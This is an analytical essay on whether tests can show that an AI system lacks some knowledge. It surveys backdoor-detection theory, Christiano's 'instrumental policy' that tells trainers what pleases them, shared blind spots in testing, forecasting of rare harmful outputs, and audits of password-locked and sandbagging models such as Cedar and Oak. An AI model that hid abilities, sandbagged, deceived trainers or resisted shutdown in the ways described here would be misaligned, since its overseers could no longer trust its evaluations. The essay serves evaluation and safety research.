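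Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether one particular input triggers it. They describe this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an original function *f*, which answers yes or no to every input, and a distribution from which inputs come.
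2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and must tell which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could only guess which was the original.

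With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. Suppose *d* is a billion and the two functions differ on one input in a trillion. The strategy that Christiano and colleagues use in their proof then fails at most about 1.5% of the time. The rarer the hidden behaviour, the better the defender does.

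When computing power is limited, the result reverses. Christiano and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, and so does an efficient *indistinguishability obfuscator*, a program that scrambles other programs so that no one can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave the same. They prove that no efficient defender can do appreciably better than chance for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker's function differs from the original on a single input. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost certainly detect the difference, so the evidence is available, but no efficient defender can extract it.

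Some kinds of program are easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. If inputs are uniformly random, Christiano and colleagues' method can detect a trigger in the time it takes to run the tree once, by counting the tests the input passes through. A blind system built from simple enough parts might be easier to check for the same reason.

The four researchers did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses what the results mean for trained systems. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the backdoor in the proof. But trained networks are already largely unreadable, so a less precise kind of concealment is much more plausible.

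ARC also doubts that the unlimited defender's strategy would work on a deceptive AI system. The defender trains fresh models on the suspect model's answers and uses their vote to estimate what the original would have done. In a real system, the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning instead of chance, and fresh models might learn the same deception. ARC is more hopeful about using records of how a model was trained. In the game, a defender who has the attacker's key can easily detect the trigger, and the training history might give testers of a real system a similar advantage.

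### Why Rice's theorem proves less than people often claim

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, to argue that nobody can verify an AI system even in principle. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a particular word. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

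This rules out a single method that can check every program, including those that may run forever, but checking a particular program may still be possible. A network with fixed weights and inputs of limited length is equivalent to a very long table with one row for every input. If the network uses random numbers, those can count as part of the input. Anyone with enough time could check every row to find out whether any output meets a stated condition.

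If inputs consist of 1,000 tokens and there are 100,000 possible tokens, the table would have to cover 10^5,000 different inputs, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A system that runs in a loop with unlimited memory is closer to what the theorem covers, but any limit on its memory and running time makes the number of cases finite again.

Checking a fixed network is therefore logically possible, but testing every row would take too much computation. A better understanding of how the network works might let testers rule out many rows at once, as the check on decision trees does. If the check were logically impossible, no discovery about the network's structure could help.

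Even with the complete table, testers would still have to recognise the knowledge when they saw it.

### Knowledge that testers cannot check

Suppose a model predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Its developers can train it by comparing each prediction with what she actually says. To predict well, the model may form a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking. Christiano points out in *Inaccessible Information* (2020) that the developers can't train it to report her thoughts in the same way, because they have nothing to compare its reports with.

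He calls information *accessible* if people can check it directly, using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also provides it. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month. All other information is *inaccessible*. People can check what their bank statement shows, but that may not tell them how much money they really have. They may also be unable to tell whether an argument that convinces them is correct.

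Developers could try to train the model to give plausible, consistent answers about what Alice is thinking. But two different models would do well in this training. One translates what it knows about her mind into words. The other, which Christiano calls the *instrumental policy*, works out which answer will please its trainers. Both give true answers when the trainers can check, and answers that look right when they can't.

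Once a model understands its training process well enough, the instrumental policy scores at least as well as honest reporting, and it may score better because the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainers. It may also be simpler to learn, since it doesn't have to translate the model's knowledge into terms people understand. Training that rewards good answers therefore can't be relied on to elicit what the model knows.

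Tests have the same problem, because the threshold *s* in a restriction claim depends on testers being able to mark the answers. If they ask a system what an official privately thinks, a low score could mean that the system doesn't know, or that the testers marked correct answers as wrong. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the same people would mark the additional answers, still without knowing what the official thinks.

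Some claims avoid this difficulty. The transit planner is dangerous if it can predict what its judges will approve, and the developers can compare those predictions with the judges' decisions without finding out what the planner represents about the judges' private reasons. A claim that a system doesn't understand the alliances in a senate would be harder to test, because people can check its predictions of how senators will vote but not necessarily its view of their private agreements.

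Christiano calls his argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that there is a way to obtain inaccessible information. Honest reporting may take less computation, for instance, because the instrumental policy first has to work out what is true and then decide what to say. However, he is sceptical of relying on a smart model's ignorance of its own situation and expects such solutions to fail over time, which counts directly against using a self-blind design as a safeguard. He would rather rely on random numbers hidden from the model.

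### Would training produce such a system?

Shlegeris accepts that a hostile AI system would look for gaps in its developers' tests, but he thinks it is a mistake for developers to treat the training process as hostile too. Training adjusts a model to improve its score, not to cause harm. If a few possible models could pass every check and then cause a disaster, the risk depends on how likely training is to produce one of them. If half the models that training might produce were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

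The backdoor theorems are limited evidence about ordinary AI systems, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove what kind of backdoor a skilled attacker can build on purpose but don't address how often training would produce one by accident.

The reply that hidden knowledge is rare defends some human-blind designs better than others, because it is less reassuring when the forbidden knowledge is useful for the task. A system trained on human writing will very probably learn a lot about people, because that helps it predict what they write. Tests could then miss this knowledge and wrongly suggest ignorance for ordinary reasons, such as poor prompts, even without a secret trigger. A system trained in a virtual world with no human data is less likely to have the knowledge in the first place.

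### Does the argument rule out all induction?

If finite testing can never establish that a system is safe, it is hard to see how anyone could rely on a bridge or a medicine. Engineers test a bridge under a limited number of loads, and doctors test a drug on a limited number of patients. In both cases, it is logically possible for every test to succeed and the next use to end in disaster, but people do not normally close a bridge for that reason.

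Christiano's own research faces the same objection, because it also relies on a finite search that finds nothing. He does not expect to prove that an AI training method is safe. At best, he expects convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible story of how the method could go wrong.

Someone who defends the worst-case argument can answer that ordinary induction from test results is unreliable if a superhuman system behaves differently when it is being tested. A bridge does not behave differently because an inspector is standing on it, but an engine's software can detect an emissions test and reduce the exhaust until the test ends. Many clean tests of such an engine would show only that it runs cleanly during tests.

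This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on more than the inputs the testers left untried. The defender also has to give reasons to think that this particular system can recognise tests and would respond by hiding what it knows, or that the testers would misjudge its answers. Evidence can make these claims more or less probable.

### Can testers predict the gains from better elicitation?

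Testers might also try to estimate the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a test brought out of a model and what a better method would. If the size of this gap followed a regular pattern, they would not need to try every procedure. They could spend a million dollars and ten staff-years on elicitation, measure how the results improved with effort, and forecast the results of ten or a hundred times as much effort. If the upper end of the forecast's 95% range reached the danger level, they would treat the model as if it had the ability.

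The forecast could be useful if each improvement adds less than the last and new methods rarely double a well-tested model's performance. If a new method sometimes makes a model ten times as capable, its range would be too wide to support any claim of inability. Nobody has established which is generally closer to the truth. GPT-4 Turbo's large improvement on the cybersecurity benchmark suggests that early results can be a very poor guide to later ones.

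Even if results follow a regular pattern and stop improving with more effort, the testers may have reached either the limit of what the model can do or the limit of their own methods, which could all miss the same knowledge. A model that holds back equally at every level of effort would produce the same flat curve. Forecasts of this kind can therefore account for improvements in methods that testers already understand, but not for the discovery of a completely different method.

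### Certainty and high probability

The worst-case argument is right that finite testing cannot give certainty when a claim covers free text, long interactions or fine-tuning. A system could have the knowledge even though the tests found none, and more tests of the same kind won't change that. Anyone who insists on the worst-case standard must reject a blind design if the only evidence that it lacks the knowledge is that tests found none. They could still accept a blind design if its possible inputs are few enough to check completely or its structure permits a proof.

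The argument shows only that a system with hidden knowledge is possible, which is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a trillion. It does not show that the system probably has the knowledge, or even that there is a serious chance of it. To get a probability, someone has to estimate how often training produces such systems and how often they would pass the tests.

In the 64-bit example, a year of failed queries should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the system has a secret trigger, because the search would miss a trigger, if there were one, more than 99.8% of the time. A tester could still be confident that there is no trigger if they had good evidence that the training process almost never creates one.

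## How much confidence failed attempts can give

Suppose the transit planner's testers write 300 prompts that ask it to predict what its judges will approve, and all 300 fail. If 1% of such prompts worked, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. By the *rule of three*, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

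The rule covers only attempts drawn in the same way as those that failed. If the testers wrote ten prompts and ran each one 30 times, their 300 answers test only ten prompts, so as many as 26% of the prompts they might have written could still work. The failed prompts also put no limit on what fine-tuning or a prompt from someone with a better idea would bring out.

The 95% confidence level means that a success rate of 1% or more would produce 300 straight failures at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the planner lacks the knowledge. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) object to confidence levels of this kind in software testing, because two programs can have the same level when one clearly deserves more trust. They ask whether a long run of passed tests means that a program has few faults or that the tests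 are bad at finding them. Testers of a restriction claim face the same question and can quantify it.

### What a shared blind spot does to the evidence

The calculation needs three probabilities:

- *p* is the probability, before any testing, that the system has the knowledge.
- *q* is the probability, if it does, of a *shared blind spot*, where every method the testers have would miss the knowledge.
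- *d* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds if the system has the knowledge and there is no shared blind spot.

If the system lacks the knowledge, all *n* attempts fail, assuming that the testers have ruled out lucky guesses. If it has the knowledge, they can all fail in two ways. There may be a shared blind spot, which has probability *q*. Or there may be none and every attempt may still miss, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)^*n* if the attempts are independent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the system has the knowledge after *n* failures is

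*p*[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)^*n*] / (*p*[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)^*n*] + 1 − *p*).

Suppose the testers start out undecided, so *p* is 0.5, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The table gives the probability that the system has the knowledge after a run of failures.

| Failed attempts | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 28% | 40% |
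| 50 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 33% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0% | 4.8% | 33% |

If there is no chance of a blind spot, fifty failures are strong evidence that the system lacks the knowledge, and further failures can strengthen that evidence without limit. If the chance of a blind spot is 5%, the probability that the system has the knowledge never falls below 4.8%. If the chance is 50%, that probability never falls below 33%, and nearly all of the decrease comes in the first fifty attempts.

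This is because a run of failures multiplies the odds that the system has the knowledge by the expression in square brackets, which can't fall below *q*. If *q* is 0.05, even an endless run of failures can reduce the odds by at most a factor of 20. That may be enough for a system trained in a virtual world without human data. If *p* starts at 1%, the probability falls to about 0.05%. For a system trained on human writing, *p* might be 95%, and the same tests would only lower it to 49%.

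The two standards of proof therefore differ mainly in how they treat *q*. If everyone accepted that *q* was zero, they would only have to agree on how many attempts to make, since every 22 failures would cut the remaining odds about tenfold. Under the worst-case standard, any *q* above zero defeats the claim, while the pragmatic standard allows a small *q* if the margin covers it. To get from even odds to a 1% chance of hidden knowledge, testers have to justify a *q* of about 1%, and repeating their existing methods won't help.

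### Knowledge that is merely hard to find

The formula is too simple because it uses a single *d* for all knowledge outside the blind spot. If the system reveals something on one attempt in a million, fifty attempts will almost certainly miss it. More attempts could find it, so it isn't a true blind spot, but testers who can make only fifty attempts should count it as one. The same applies to the 64-bit trigger.

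How rare the testers allow such cases to be can matter more than their initial opinion of the system. Bertolino and Strigini show this for software in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (1996). They suppose that a faulty program's failure rate lies somewhere between a lower bound and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely, and compare two assessors after a million passed tests:

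- One assessor began with a 10% belief that the program had no faults, but was certain that any fault would cause at least one failure per million runs.
- The other began with a 50% belief, but allowed for failure rates as low as one in 10^14.

The assessor who started with the lower opinion of the program ends up more confident in it. In a continuous version of their model, the figures are about 87% and 64%.

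Bertolino and Strigini warn that a lower bound of this kind is a very strong assumption, because no test result can revise it. A probability set to zero beforehand stays at zero. Testers who set *q* to zero make the same kind of assumption, which will make their fifty failures look far more convincing than they should.

### Estimating the chance of a blind spot

Testers can't learn *q* from failed attempts on the system itself, because they would see the same failures if the system knew nothing. They need cases where someone else knows what the model knows. In a *planted-knowledge test*, one group hides knowledge in a model, and another group, which doesn't know what was hidden, tries to recover it.

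Suppose a team recovers the knowledge from all 20 models in such a test. The exact form of the rule of three only puts an upper limit of about 14% on the team's miss rate. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the team to succeed on about 300 models without a miss. An average estimate of the miss rate is less severe than an upper limit. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a software development method that has worked every time so far. Starting from ignorance, they put the chance that it works again after *n* successes at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, that chance is 21/22, which would make the team's *q* about 4.5%.

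Littlewood and Strigini add that such estimates have two sources of error. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, which a larger sample can correct. The new product may also come from a different population than the sample, and enlarging the sample doesn't correct that. For planted knowledge, the second error is the serious one, because people hid the knowledge in ways they had thought of. If training hides knowledge differently, the team's 20 successes may be little evidence about the system they are testing.

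Researchers could also collect past cases in which a team concluded that a model lacked an ability, and count how often a later method brought it out. This would underestimate how often such conclusions are wrong, because it would leave out abilities that every later method also missed.

#### Several teams and several methods

Testers could try to lower *q* by adding methods that work differently. If prompting and fine-tuning would each miss the knowledge 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. Aerospace engineers hoped for the same benefit when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one.

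To test whether different versions of a program fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli of NASA describe the result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are hard for everybody. If one version fails on an input, it is probably a hard input, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

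The same thing could happen with hidden knowledge. Suppose half of the ways in which a system might store a piece of knowledge are easy, so that neither prompting nor fine-tuning ever misses it, and half are hard, so that each method independently misses it 40% of the time. Each method has an average miss rate of 20%, but both miss the knowledge 8% of the time, twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent overall. Testers therefore shouldn't multiply the average miss rates together. A second method is still worth having, though. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using diverse versions of a program brings some increase in reliability over a single version.

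Engineers also can't easily check whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures about a thousandfold.

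#### Why the estimate should rise with the gap

Some of *q* comes from the marking. In software testing, an *oracle* is the person or program that decides whether a test result is correct, and Bertolino and Strigini define its *coverage* as the chance that it notices an error when there is one. If the testers randomly miss half of the planner's revealing answers, *d* falls from 10% to 5%, and doubling the number of attempts makes up for it. If they always miss one kind of answer, and the planner's knowledge shows up only in that kind, more attempts won't help.

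There are three reasons to raise *q* as the gap in ability between a system and its testers grows. The testers consistently misjudge more kinds of answer. The system also becomes more likely to recognise a test, and if it withholds knowledge for that reason, neither prompting nor fine-tuning will elicit it. Finally, the planted-knowledge results become less relevant, because they come from models that people could build and understand.

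Greater capability could also make elicitation easier, since a better model may follow a prompt that confused an older one. But that raises *d*, the chance that an attempt works outside the blind spot, which hardly matters after fifty attempts. If the gap raises *d* from 10% to 30% and *q* from 5% to 20%, fifty failures leave a 17% chance that the system has the knowledge, up from 5.2%.

### The billion-hour problem

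Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before anyone tried to show that an AI system lacks knowledge. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this requirement reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and a critical computer is only one of many systems on board that could fail.

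A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli use a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Engineers who ran ten copies of the system at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With ten thousand copies, the average wait would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten.

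Running the tests faster helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing, while a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Faster testing can help with some blind designs. The transit planner, for example, may produce a handful of designs in its working life, and its developers can run it many thousands of times beforehand.

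Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian reasoning. If an engineer starts with no particular opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. An even chance of a billion more hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost that confident before testing, because the test adds very little.

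Software can be reliable even when these limits keep testers from showing it. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that engineers who achieve such reliability can't know it until the product has been in use for a very long time. A blind design might likewise be as ignorant as its designers hoped, even if no one can show it in advance.

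Software faults that rarely cause errors are also common, even when nobody has hidden them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Testers of an AI system should therefore expect some knowledge to appear very rarely, even if the system has no reason to conceal it.

#### What the regulators did

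Aviation authorities dropped the numerical requirement for software. According to the guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote, its drafters found no way to estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. The guidance calls for good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that this kind of evidence falls far short of what the original requirement demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes another standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, for much the same reason.

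The British nuclear industry's guidelines didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the tests had shown. A plant that needed to be safer had to add separate safety mechanisms. A similar rule for blind designs would set a minimum for the assumed probability of hidden knowledge, perhaps 5%, and accept only designs that remain safe enough at that probability.

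Reliability requirements have since become stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 look back at their paper, reports that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Twenty years earlier, the figure for the Sizewell B reactor was one in 10 million. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt shifted to whether the test software and the oracle could be trusted. In the terms used here, engineers could make *n* much larger, but *q* remained a problem.

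### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Testers of language models can get more information than a pass-or-fail test gives engineers. A model that refuses a request may still have a small, measurable probability of complying, and testers can study how that probability varies between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what a model will do over many more queries than they test.

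They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They measured the elicitation probabilities for a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, then used the ten highest to extrapolate to the highest they would expect among as many as 90,000 queries.

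The extrapolation relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probability, *P*, among a set of queries. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log *P* tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the query most likely to elicit the behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so among 100 queries, and a one-in-10,000 chance among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ *P* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the highest chance will be about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and one in 60 for 100,000. Evaluators could therefore detect a risk of the behaviour even if their test never produced it.

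When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the highest-risk query, 72% were within that range across all their settings. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because sampling full answers took a lot of computation.

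They also tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On multiple-choice questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no sampled instruction had pushed the probability past one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

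#### Making rare answers common

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), presents a way to measure the small probabilities themselves with less computation. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once using its most likely words. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

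Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to avoid drawing so many samples. They alter the model's internal values to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it once in ten. The altered version then produces about 50 harmful answers in 500 samples. Each counts for a thousandth, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

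The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, one innocent rewording of a question about belittling people because of their gender raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A tester who asked the original question 10,000 times could reasonably conclude that the model never answers it, even though asking the reworded version 2,000 times would probably produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of a set of 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the unseen 70%.

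#### What the forecasts assume

Both methods suit a developer who worries that ordinary users will occasionally get past a model's refusals. The models in these experiments mostly have the harmful information, so the forecasts concern how often they reveal it, whereas a blind design needs evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source, which excludes people who adapt their queries to the model's answers or use the model in new ways. Angell and colleagues need access to the model's weights and a direction in which to push the model, which they find by comparing its internal values on safe and unsafe examples. Testers would have no such examples for knowledge they can't recognise. Angell and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated judge makes mistakes, and that a sufficiently strong misaligned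 system could behave harmfully without the judge detecting it.

If the transit planner uses its model of the judges only when a request carries the city's digital signature, every test query without that signature may have a negligible elicitation probability. The ten highest values would then show no sign of the behaviour, and the forecast for 90,000 queries could wrongly indicate that the behaviour is unlikely to appear.

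## Running a best-effort elicitation and checking whether it works

Failed attempts to elicit knowledge are stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the attempts were good. Under the pragmatic standard, the transit planner's testers have to make a best effort and have evidence that the same effort finds knowledge in models that have it. It makes sense to start with the methods that need the fewest resources. The testers remove refusals, prompt with examples, add tools and reasoning time, fine-tune on part of the topic, read the model's internal values, and finally ask another team to repeat the work.

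UK AISI uses a checklist for elicitation experiments. Its researchers spent two months standardising their practice because existing methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer between models or tasks. They begin by measuring a baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a small pilot. They also check how the training questions differ from the test questions, and whether any test data has leaked into training. During the experiment, they fix gross failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and go through every prompting technique that might help.

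The checklist also asks researchers to report negative results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. These reports matter even more for a restriction claim, because the failed attempts are the evidence. If a team records only what worked, nobody can tell later how many prompts it tried.

A team could follow every item and still miss knowledge that a model has. UK AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats some of its own guidance as evolving norms. To measure how often a careful team misses something, researchers need models whose hidden knowledge they already know about.

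### Models with known secrets

Greenblatt and colleagues built some of the first password-locked models in 2024. They fine-tuned capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code, mostly with models of about seven billion parameters. An elicitation method succeeds if it restores the good answers without the password.

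Besides the model that concealed the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues made one that gives hints about a secret word without saying it and another that follows encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team from UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming. The two underperforming models were Cedar, which did badly on many tasks unless it received a password, and Oak, which did badly only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team could compare all five with a weaker model it knew to be harmless.

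In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so the researchers did not need to plant any secrets themselves. These models often refuse or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. The test had 90 questions, and a full set of answers would mention more than 1,500 facts.

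### Removing refusals

A model that declines to answer gets the same low score as one that doesn't know. Testers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with all requests. Redwood Research expects such training to remove any widespread reluctance, because some training requests will provoke it. If a model holds back on only a few important tasks, the training may never include them.

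Taylor and colleagues saw this step fail. When they trained their models to answer harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak recovered its hidden abilities, and most scores got worse. They note that Benton and colleagues in 2024 and Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025 had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training. Such earlier work often used training questions much more similar to the test questions.

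If refusals disappear and the score stays low, the testers know that open refusal wasn't the main obstacle. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be giving wrong answers in place of refusals, so they have to keep testing.

### Prompting with examples

The next step is to show the model examples of good answers. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated factual questions before each censored question was one of the most effective methods Casademunt and colleagues tried. Ordinary chat examples also helped, which suggests that much of the effect came from having more earlier conversation, not from the answers being truthful. Using more than 16 examples made the results worse, so a team that stopped at 4 or started at 64 would have underestimated what the model knew.

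Testers can also write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, which is called *prefilling*. In tests by Cywiński and colleagues, prefilling methods let the auditor discover the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. The results improved a good deal when the auditor combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

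Prompting misled the blue team in the auditing game. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for unusually large improvements. Taylor and colleagues report that Cedar, which was hiding a great deal, improved less than some harmless models. Different harmless models also responded to different prompts, so the team could not use the trusted model to judge how much improvement was normal.

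A score that changes when it shouldn't is a warning sign that the elicitation has missed something. If a Bible verse raises the transit planner's score by six points, the testers have no reason to think their best prompt has reached the planner's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Testers would not have noticed this without varying the user's description.

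### Adding tools and reasoning time

Some knowledge appears only when the test setup lets a model work through the problem. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software, or *harness*, and up to 99.9% on the same day with a harness that preserves its reasoning. The first result would have supported a claim that the model scores below 70% on these games, even though the second exceeds that limit by almost 30 points.

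Extra reasoning helps a model that has to work something out, but it may do little for one that has learned to withhold the answer. Casademunt and colleagues found that letting the censored models reason before answering had no significant effect on their honesty.

Testers may also give the model tools suited to how people work rather than how the model works. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A test that allowed only as many checks as a person needs could make such an agent perform worse.

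When elicitation misses a capability at this stage, the transcripts often show signs of it, such as commands that fail or a history that disappears halfway through a game. But these signs can be ambiguous. Oak often failed the hacking challenges because its tool commands went wrong. The blue team noticed, but the harmless comparison model made similar mistakes, so the team became only moderately more suspicious. Oak did badly when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation and well when it had two-space indentation, so reformatting the list, even by chance, would have unlocked it. It therefore makes sense to vary formatting details even when there is no obvious reason why they should matter.

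### Fine-tuning on part of the topic

Fine-tuning worked better than any other method on the password-locked models. On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a complete program does. When criticizing faulty code, the models improved quickly but never performed as well as they did with the password.

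Weak demonstrations limited how much the models improved, however many examples they saw. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models usually became better than Llama 7B but stayed well below their own hidden level. This becomes a serious problem when the system is better than anyone who could write the demonstrations.

Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't demonstrate one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. In experiments on locked models, this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A training curve that stays flat near zero is weak evidence of ignorance, because the model may never have produced a successful attempt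 to reinforce.

#### When part of the topic is enough

For a restriction claim, testers need to know whether training a model on one part of a topic brings out its knowledge of the rest. In password-locked models, it usually did. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 problems from one area of mathematics and recovered performance in the other areas just as well. Training on one locked subject could even unlock subjects that had different passwords, but training on a subject that had never been locked didn't help much.

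The results for Cedar and Oak show that the success of elicitation depends heavily on what the model is hiding. After training on one solved science question, Cedar improved by 17 percentage points on the hacking challenges and by 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak improved by 7 points on the reasoning task it was trained on and not at all on hacking. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a single solved hacking challenge, its hacking score rose by about 35 points.

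During the game, the blue team had only tried training Oak on tasks other than hacking. It had correctly suspected Oak in the first phase, but when Oak's hacking didn't improve, it lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. The failed attempt made the team's estimate less accurate because the team took it as evidence about Oak's hacking ability, which the training hadn't affected.

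Redwood Research illustrates the same risk with ten dangerous tasks, of which testers use five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on colluding with other models, and that task is one of the five used for testing, the training won't discourage it from holding back. With a random split, this happens half the time. Testers could train on collusion as well, but a high score may then show only that the model has just learned to collude.

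### Telling revealing from teaching

When training raises a score, the testers have to ask how much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. In the auditing game, fine-tuning raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The password contained no information about hacking, so those 13 points are a fair measure of what Oak was concealing. The rest of the gain may have come from new learning, or from existing abilities that the password didn't bring out.

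Harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions after a single demonstration, so the blue team kept suspecting it. At noughts and crosses, most models approached 100% after training. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. A tester who saw only the scores might conclude that these models had all been hiding the ability.

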